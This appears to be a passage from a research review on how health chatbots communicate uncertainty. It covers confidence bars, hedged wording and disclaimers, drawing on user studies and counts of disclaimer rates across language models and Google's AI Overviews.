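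Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays on 192 people without medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard yes/no questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. To help them, they were given answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. A second saw a bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against it, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. Everyone could open the answer's links or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

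The acceptance gaps below come from the agreement rates that the researchers estimated for right and wrong answers.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Bar with one figure | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
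| Red words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly widened the acceptance gap. It was almost 10 percentage points narrower in the group shown the bar than in the group shown no display, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and with 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Accuracy did not improve either, which follows from the result for the gap, because when half the answers are wrong and every question has two options, a user's accuracy is 50% plus half their acceptance gap.

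Shading words in red raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not make people more selective. Villavicencio and colleagues think the cues gave local reassurance, which seems plausible because marking a few words in red makes the rest of the text look approved. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

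The bar lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, and the diagram lowered it to 3.96. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between groups.

One explanation the researchers offer for the lack of improvement is that LLMs' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. The study deliberately used uncorrected estimates. This explanation doesn't fit the bar group very well. The bars beside the four wrong answers showed uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the bars beside right answers showed 52%, 21% and 7%. On a yes/no question, uncertainty above 50% means that the opposite answer is more likely to be right. Someone who chose the opposite answer whenever uncertainty was above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%, which is better than any group managed over all eight.

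The bar group therefore had a fairly good signal but seems to have made little use of it, perhaps partly because of the design. A long bar and a high number usually mean a good score, but here they meant that the answer was doubtful, so a hurried reader could take "87%" as an endorsement. The experiment did not test for that misreading. One participant complained of not understanding "how the certainty was determined", which would be another reason to ignore the figure.

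The sample also limits how far the result applies to the public. Participants needed a degree, experience with LLMs and some familiarity with data analysis. Many already distrusted AI on medical matters, and the search panel encouraged them to check its answers. A display may be more useful to people who start out less sceptical, though it may also mislead them more.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

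Interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people can read a figure correctly and still misunderstand what it means. The researchers showed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, mock-ups of a conversation about a medicine's side effects. Some thought a confidence percentage meant the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant, who thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings within one interview.

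These readings would lead users to act differently. If "85%" is the chance that an answer is right, about one such answer in seven is wrong, so checking makes sense. If it means that 85% of the text is accurate, the user might look for one bad sentence in an otherwise sound answer. If it means that the AI has verified its work, the user seems to have no reason to check. A short explanation beside the figure, which interviewees asked for, might prevent some of this confusion, but Warren and colleagues did not test whether it would.

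Most of the eight people preferred percentages to the labels "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. One said that for a question about their own health, they would want the figure to be 100%. No display could honestly show 100%, and a user who expects it may treat 85% as a failure.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least monthly. More respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health (79%) than about any other topic in the survey. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind looking for more information online and reviewing the sources provided. People who want to know when a chatbot is unsure may not think to ask, or may not trust its reply.

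### High, low, 85% and 30%

The same paper's experiment was much larger, with 5,151 US adults who use generative AI at least monthly. Each looked at one phone screenshot of a chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds, then rated it. The answer was either right or wrong, and was about caring for a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw no indicator. The others saw either a high/low label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

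The labetalol item gives a lay reader little help in telling the right answer from the wrong one. The right answer gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. For patients who need the highest doses, the right answer gave up to 2,400 mg a day and the wrong one up to 7,400 mg. Apart from the numbers, the two answers were nearly identical, and both advised the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

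Across all three topics, people who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.62. Answers marked high-confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. The confidence level shown therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

The two effects did not interact, so it is reasonable to add them. On that rough calculation, right answers marked high would average 3.85 and wrong answers marked low 3.54, a difference of 0.31 points. If the markings were reversed, right answers would average 3.70 and wrong answers 3.69. Accurate markings would therefore roughly double the small difference that people perceived between right and wrong answers, while reversed markings would nearly remove it.

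The form of the indicator mattered even less. Trust was highest with the high/low label, followed by source icons, and lowest with percentages. The differences between percentages and the other two were statistically significant but tiny, and no indicator differed significantly from having none. This ranking conflicts with the interviewees' preference for numbers. One reason might be that people can see a 15% chance of error in "85%" but can't get a figure from "High confidence". If so, the lower trust is not a reason to avoid percentages, because calibrated trust takes the chance of error into account.

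People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators had weaker effects on medical questions, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high versus low confidence did not vary significantly by topic. The comparison between topics is also flawed because only the medical answers routinely told readers to consult a professional, which may have made those answers sound less certain.

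After the ratings, the researchers told participants whether the answer had been right and asked again about trust. The differences in trust between indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence marking and by 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters most in the end and that developers should probably err towards modest confidence.

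The conclusion about accuracy applies to people who find out whether an answer was right. The woman with asthma has to decide before anyone can tell her, so for people in her position the first set of ratings is the relevant one. In those ratings, the indicators had a small effect. It is hard to judge from this experiment how much that effect matters in practice, because participants saw a single static screenshot and had no decision to make.

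### Source labels as a confidence cue

Reference links can raise trust in AI answers even when the links are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested AI search answers with 4,927 US adults, using nine queries, including one about how often adults need vaccines. Reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. Invalid or invented links had the same effect as valid ones, and the effect was larger among people with less education.

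The same experiment tested highlighting text in green when the AI had high confidence in it and in orange when it had low confidence. Both colours lowered trust. This does not necessarily contradict the rise in agreement that Villavicencio and colleagues found with red words. Li and Aral measured how credible a passage seemed, while Villavicencio and colleagues recorded which answer people submitted, and people can submit an answer they find less credible if they have no better one.

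Other research is more favorable to citing sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which source citations were associated with less overreliance, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the research as mixed, since access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations raise trust even where the support is weak. The most likely explanation is that sources help people who read them and only reassure people who don't. Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they often wouldn't click on sources when in a hurry.

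Developers can reduce that effort by showing the relevant passage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study outside health, people who saw the retrieved passages judged AI answers faster than people who had only the full document, and were no less accurate overall. However, they were somewhat less accurate on answers that combined several pieces of information. Health answers often do this because they have to fit general guidance to one person's age, symptoms and medicines.

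### Does a display guide checking or replace it?

The best argument for showing confidence is that people have limited time to check answers, and a display can help them use it on the doubtful ones. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a rating would show "how much research I should put in myself". Some behaviour in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment fits this argument. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. Those who saw the bar also reported searching the internet more often when the AI was wrong. Without a display, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

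But the diagram also reduced checking overall. People clicked a link on 55.7% of answers without a display and 31.8% with the diagram, while web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Afterwards, twelve people in the diagram group explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five in the bar group and four in the red-words group. One had felt no need because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that the diagram replaced independent fact-checking.

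That conclusion seems a little harsh for web searches. When an answer was wrong, people who saw the diagram searched about as often as people without a display did across all answers. Most of the reduction therefore came from right answers, where a search gains little. The two groups were also about equally accurate, but this does not show that the missing checks were harmless, because checking did not help much in this experiment. One participant reported carefully verifying answers and being very confident in them, but got half of them wrong. Skipping a check could do more harm on easier questions, where a quick look at a reliable page would expose the error.

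Studies outside health point to a similar trade-off. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes one laboratory study in which confidence highlighting helped users catch errors. It describes another in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably improve how well their reliance matched the accuracy of the answers. Warren and colleagues add that this kind of highlighting made people more likely to reject correct answers.

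A misleading confidence figure is a more serious problem than one that people ignore. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People adopted wrong advice 41% of the time when the figure was 10 points too high, compared with 28% when it was accurate. Only 26% of the people shown inflated figures noticed. Those shown figures that were 10 points too low rejected more of the correct advice. Both groups gained less from the AI's help than the group shown accurate figures.

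Errors of that size are realistic, judging by the 6 to 13 points that Boie and colleagues measured on medical exam questions. Showing high certainty may also make users more confident in their own decisions. It did so in a non-health experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and it had a larger effect than whether the AI's advice was correct.

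Li and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told participants during practice whether the AI was over- or underconfident, and gave them feedback on every practice task. This time 74% recognised the overconfident AI, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its correct ones, so their final results did not significantly improve.

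Whether a display is worthwhile therefore depends on how accurate it is and what users can do about a low figure. A well-tested "55%" beside the advice to rest until morning would give the woman with asthma a reason to look further, if help was easy to reach. An inflated "95%" could lead her to go back to bed. Without good test results, a company would do better to leave out the figures and show the passage that supports the answer.

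## Hedged wording inside the answer

A hedge is part of the answer's wording, so anyone who reads the hedged sentence also reads the doubt. A user can read an answer without reading a figure such as "Confidence: 55%" beside it. A hedge can also apply to one claim without affecting the others. For example, a chatbot could write "Sitting upright should help. This may be a mild flare-up, but I can't judge that from your message." That hedges the diagnosis without weakening the advice on posture, which a single percentage for the whole reply could not do.

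Hedged wording is less precise than a figure such as "55%", because "may be" and "probably" suggest different chances to different readers.

### What readers take "likely" and "rare" to mean

One person may read "likely" as a chance of at least 50% and another as at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review. Most studies find that each person's reading stays fairly consistent over time, though some have found that it changes with context.

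Interpretations of probability words vary at least as much in health. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay adults. Between studies, the average estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and for "common" from 34% to 71%. Because these are group averages, individual readers must differ by more.

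Official definitions have not stopped patients from overestimating the risks described by words like "common" and "rare". In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and a "rare" one affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describe a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read "common" estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

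The results differ when people are given a frequency and asked to choose the official word for it. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, only 29% of patients chose "uncommon", the official word, for a frequency of 1 in 200, while 45% chose "common". This seems inconsistent with people reading "common" as 34%, since 1 in 200 is only 0.5%. Part of the reason may be that these patients had five words to assign to five frequencies. Whatever the reason, a designer cannot simply shift the official scale to match what the public means.

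These words describe how often something happens, while a chatbot's hedge usually describes how likely its answer is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested phrases of the second kind and found that 4% of people relied on an answer after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "confident" is far too large to be.

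Adding a number to the word may help. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. But the word can still distort how people read the number. In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, adding a verbal label to a numerical range raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, and the increase was significant for four of them.

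### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of LLM hedges on medical questions. The researchers asked 404 US crowd workers eight hard yes/no questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Copilot responses from July 2023, and half were wrong.

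One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Users' accuracy | Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) |
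|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI, raised their accuracy and reduced their intention to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. People without AI were the most accurate, which is less surprising given that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

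The randomly placed hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong, so they most likely helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. A search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one, so more searching can widen the acceptance gap. The estimates for individual answers fit this explanation.

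| Answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

The increases are small and come from an exploratory analysis. Within each group, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged and unhedged answers. Still, the direction is more encouraging than Villavicencio and colleagues' result with bars, diagrams and red words. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues' participants searched less to begin with, which left more room for a hedge to increase checking. Their no-hedge group searched for 19% of answers, compared with about a third in Villavicencio and colleagues' study.

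Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, but this holds only when whole groups are compared. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 13.8 points and the first-person hedge by a nonsignificant 6.1. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group), while the impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information.

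Hedging some answers could also make the rest look verified. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". However, the results show no sign of harm from this. When a wrong answer carried no hedge, the impersonal group gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who saw no hedges at all.

### What readers infer from the text

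Even without a hedge, readers form a view of how sure a model is, and that view is often wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this error with 301 US participants. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations, written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia, mostly outside health. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

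The models' confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the ordinary explanations did not convey which answers were doubtful. People who read those explanations scored about 0.60, not much better than guessing, and they also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Readers gave lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure". But longer explanations raised their estimates without making them better at telling right answers from wrong (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation). If a health chatbot opens with a hedge and continues for six paragraphs, the length may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

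Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these, readers' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but readers' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam-question experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like a low confidence score, a hedge seems to improve decisions mainly when people have a better source to consult, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

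Newer and larger studies have found small effects. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one version of the answer about labetalol included the sentence "However, not all the sources I checked agree on this information." Across topics, the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between sentences like this, labels and percentages. People felt slightly better equipped to judge the answer with source icons and a sentence than with a prominent confidence label (3.50 versus 3.34 out of 5).

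*Signals, Evidence, and Context* covers 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations on all subjects. After replies with uncertain wording, the ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who simply carried on was 10% higher, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 4% higher. The logs include only what users typed to the chatbot, not any searching they did elsewhere, which was probably the main benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

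### Why models hedge too little or too uniformly

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which chatbots had to identify the source of snippets from news articles. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies. Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about what causes this kind of overconfidence. One is that companies train models on people's choices between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which can be too convincing. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable next words may be ones that support it.

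Adding hedges would not help much if they all meant the same thing. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ignored how people read each hedge and asked only whether a model used it consistently. For every sentence containing a given hedge, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence:

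confidence behind a hedge = average of (1 − share of sampled answers that contradict the sentence)

Average confidence was similar across different hedges, so the choice of word was less informative than it would be if "probably" averaged 0.8 and "possibly" 0.4. The standard deviation of the hedges' averages was about 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The meanings of hedges also shifted between tasks. A hedge's average predicted GPT-5's confidence to within 0.11 on the same kind of task, but only to within 0.26 on a different kind.

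The ranking of hedges was fairly stable across tasks for most models, but largely because Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" in the ranking. Excluding it lowered the rank correlation between tasks for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore a better indicator of its confidence than which hedge it uses. Readers can likewise tell "not sure" from "sure" but disagree about how much confidence the wordings in between express.

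### Tying a hedge to a confidence estimate

A developer can set the hedge by rule instead of letting the model choose it. Steyvers and colleagues' rule uses two confidence cut-offs. The reply expresses low confidence below the lower cut-off, medium confidence between the two, and high confidence above the higher one. This takes two prompts, one for the answer and its confidence and one for an explanation with the matching wording. *MetaFaith* (2025) tries to get the same result with instructions alone. One of its prompts tells the model to reflect on its confidence before each assertion, and another tells it that it recently made an overconfident decision and suffered for it. This method takes less computation and can work claim by claim, but it depends on the model's ability to assess itself.

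Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of where the cut-off for hedging should be. Their first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and h the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. The hedge does more good than harm when:

(1 − p) × 8.4 × h > p × 3.0

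If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, the tool should hedge only answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful, the cut-off rises to about 92%. For the impersonal hedge, which led people to reject more right answers, the cut-offs are about 57% and 84%. The inputs are imprecise and come from a system that was wrong half the time, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. A tool that is usually right should hedge selectively, and more readily where a mistake could be dangerous.

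### Three versions of the asthma reply

A confidence estimate can determine how strongly an answer is hedged, but it does not identify what information is missing. Three versions of the chatbot's reply to the woman with asthma show that this difference matters to her.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| No hedge | "This sounds like a mild flare-up. Rest upright and ring the practice at eight." |
| Blanket hedge | "I'm not completely sure, and asthma varies from person to person, but this sounds like a mild flare-up. Rest upright and ring the practice at eight. If you're worried, speak to a healthcare professional." |
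| Specific hedge | "I can't tell how severe this is without knowing whether you can say a full sentence in one breath. If you can't, or if your inhaler is wearing off within four hours, get emergency help now. Otherwise this sounds like a mild flare-up, and you can rest upright and ring the practice at eight." |

The blanket hedge lowers her confidence in the advice without offering an alternative. She is already worried, and the only professional it names isn't available until eight. The answer with the specific hedge includes the same wrong guess about a mild flare-up, but also a test she can apply. She has used her inhaler three times in two hours, so she meets the second condition and should get help. A better system would have used what she had already written about the inhaler and told her, without hedging, to get help straight away.

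The danger signs come before the reassurance because a frightened reader may stop after the first line or two.

Kim, Steyvers and Warren and their colleagues all tested general expressions of doubt, not hedges that name a missing fact. The closest evidence, on chatbots that ask for the fact before answering, is cautionary. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Some had to answer two questions about their preferences before they saw the AI's recommendation. Those asked were more satisfied with the result but spent less time reviewing it and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement they had been given. They were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered.

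The woman might therefore be less likely to resist advice to rest if the chatbot had first asked about her breathing. Stating the condition in the reply could reduce this risk, because she could see the rule and apply it herself, but that would need testing.

### Discarded advice and anxiety

Hedging can also make people reject good advice. In Kim and colleagues' study, an impersonal hedge reduced acceptance of correct answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. Opening with such a hedge would be dangerous when the answer correctly advises calling an ambulance.

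Health tools should hedge the uncertain claim but state the recommended action plainly. For example, "I can't tell whether this is asthma or a chest infection, but either way you need help tonight" expresses uncertainty about the diagnosis without weakening the advice to get help. To do this, a tool needs separate confidence estimates for the cause and the action.

Hedges might also make people anxious. Kim and colleagues did not measure anxiety, but research on medicines suggests that wording can affect how people feel. In a placebo trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 54.5% of people who read the standard negative wording about side effects blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive version. Vague doubt could plausibly have a similar effect on someone who is already short of breath.

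A specific hedge may also be frightening, since it mentions emergency help, but it gives the user a sign to look for and a step to take if she finds it, which "I'm not completely sure" does not. If her attack is mild, she can use the same check to rule out the listed danger signs.

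## Disclaimers and general warnings

A company can write one disclaimer and show it with every answer, whereas a hedge has to fit the answer it qualifies. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a safe answer about hay fever and to dangerous advice that a woman with asthma should rest until morning, so it doesn't help users tell the two apart.

### From noticing to acting

A disclaimer changes what a user does only if four things happen in order. She must notice a line of small text below the reply, understand that "mistakes" can include dangerous advice as well as a wrong date, and judge that the warning is relevant to this answer and not just to chatbots in general. Then she must act on it, for instance by ringing an emergency line.

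Some users drop out at each step between being shown a disclaimer and acting on it, and the losses compound. In an invented example, 60% of users notice a disclaimer, 80% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to their case, and half of those act on it, which is 12% of all users. Making the text so large that everyone notices it would raise the figure only to 20%, because most people would still drop out at the later steps.

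General disclaimers are hard to act on partly because the standard wording doesn't tell people what to do. Zhou and colleagues draw on older theories of health warnings, which distinguish the threat from efficacy, a person's belief that they can do something about it. They cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. A warning about smoking implies that smokers should stop, but "AI can make mistakes" implies no such obvious response. Few people would conclude that they should never ask a chatbot anything, and the disclaimer doesn't indicate which questions to take elsewhere.

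Repetition makes people less likely to notice a warning or think it relevant. This effect, usually called habituation, is partly a sensible response. The chatbot in the earlier example gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong. If a notice appears under all 100, an answer with the notice has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed without it. If the same notice appeared under 15 of the wrong answers and only 10 of the right ones, 60% of the marked answers would be wrong, compared with 7% of the unmarked ones, so users would have good reason to keep reading it.

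Models include disclaimers in only some answers, and those are not necessarily the risky ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case included disclaimers and how often they were potentially harmful.

### Notices on the page and disclaimers in the answer

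ChatGPT and Gemini show a disclaimer at the bottom of the window, but a model can also put one in its reply, such as "I'm not a doctor". The user is already reading the reply, and a disclaimer there stays with the answer if she copies it into a message or has her phone read it aloud. Most research has counted only disclaimers in the reply.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that disclaimers had almost disappeared from the models' answers. They collected 500 common patient questions, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results, and asked models from five companies each question three times. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor.

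By that definition, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model had a disclaimer. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

The 2022 figure of 26.3% is a weak baseline for the trend because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues ran every test between February and April 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released. GPT-3.5 Turbo put disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medicines. Mental health questions therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the 26.3%, and the rate for medicines had almost no room to fall. The models averaged for 2024 also varied widely, from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

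The team also asked models to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three gave practically none, so the average across the four models, weighted equally, is about 10%. That would mean disclaimers on images roughly halved.

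Models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern, because even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. They recommend a mandatory disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The models already adapted their disclaimers a little, giving more for high-risk images than for low-risk ones.

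### What later counts found

Warnings appear much more common when studies also count advice to see a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real patient queries in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient to consult a professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither that advice nor a disclaimer. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers in this one explicitly sent the patient to a professional.

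An older study also found referrals to be more common than disclaimers. In *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B* (2024), ChatGPT-3.5 recommended a doctor or other provider in 61.4% of its answers but used phrases such as "I am not a doctor" in only 10.8% of its answers on clinical practice.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily et al., 2026), the largest recent count, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. An LLM judged that 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional and 11% contained a not-a-doctor disclaimer. The 85% figure is approximate, since human coders found such advice in only 74% of the answers they checked and often disagreed with each other about it.

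| Models and questions | "I'm not a doctor" or similar | Advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, hepatitis B | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Four models released in 2025, common patient questions | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Four models tested in July 2025, real patient queries | Not counted separately | 97% |
| 41 models in 2026, mental health | 11% | 85% |

The 11% does not mean that disclaimers have come back, because Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, where disclaimers have always been more common, and a few models gave most of the disclaimers. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave one in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The study also found no clear pattern across model generations. When people described their own symptoms, the rate for Google's models fell from 62% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% in Gemini 3.7 Flash. Among Alibaba's models, it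 rose from 8% in Qwen3-8B to 91% in Qwen 3.5 Plus, then fell to 4% in Qwen 3.8 Max. Such large swings suggest that disclaimers depend more on how a company trained a particular model than on any general trend.

Later evidence on images conflicts. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers in all their answers to written questions about back pain but in none of their answers about images, though each model answered only five image questions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found none in the answers that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave about mammograms. The images and questions differed between studies, so a rate measured on one kind of scan is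 weak evidence of the rate on another.

These figures also leave out part of what users see. The teams led by Sharma, Reis and Flathers all collected answers through the companies' programming interfaces, which return only the model's text. A model with a disclaimer rate of zero may still run in an app that shows "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured a decline only in the warnings that models write. Those were the hardest to overlook, but people using the app may still see others.

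### The warning behind "Show more"

The notice on Google's AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, was even easier to overlook. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, published in The Guardian in February 2026, reported that Google showed no disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the article, users had to press "Show more" and read to the end of the expanded answer to find the notice, which was in a smaller, lighter font: "For medical advice or a diagnosis, consult a professional." It also included a warning that AI responses may include mistakes.

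Google did not deny the placement. A spokesperson said it was "inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional medical advice", because the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate".

An earlier audit gives some reason to doubt Google's claim. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care and checked the results by hand. Only 11% of the AI Overviews contained any medical safeguard, as did 7% of featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a passage from one web page. These figures make "frequently" hard to defend for this subject, but they do not refute the claim, since many of the searches asked when something happens or how much of something to expect, and not every such answer needs a warning.

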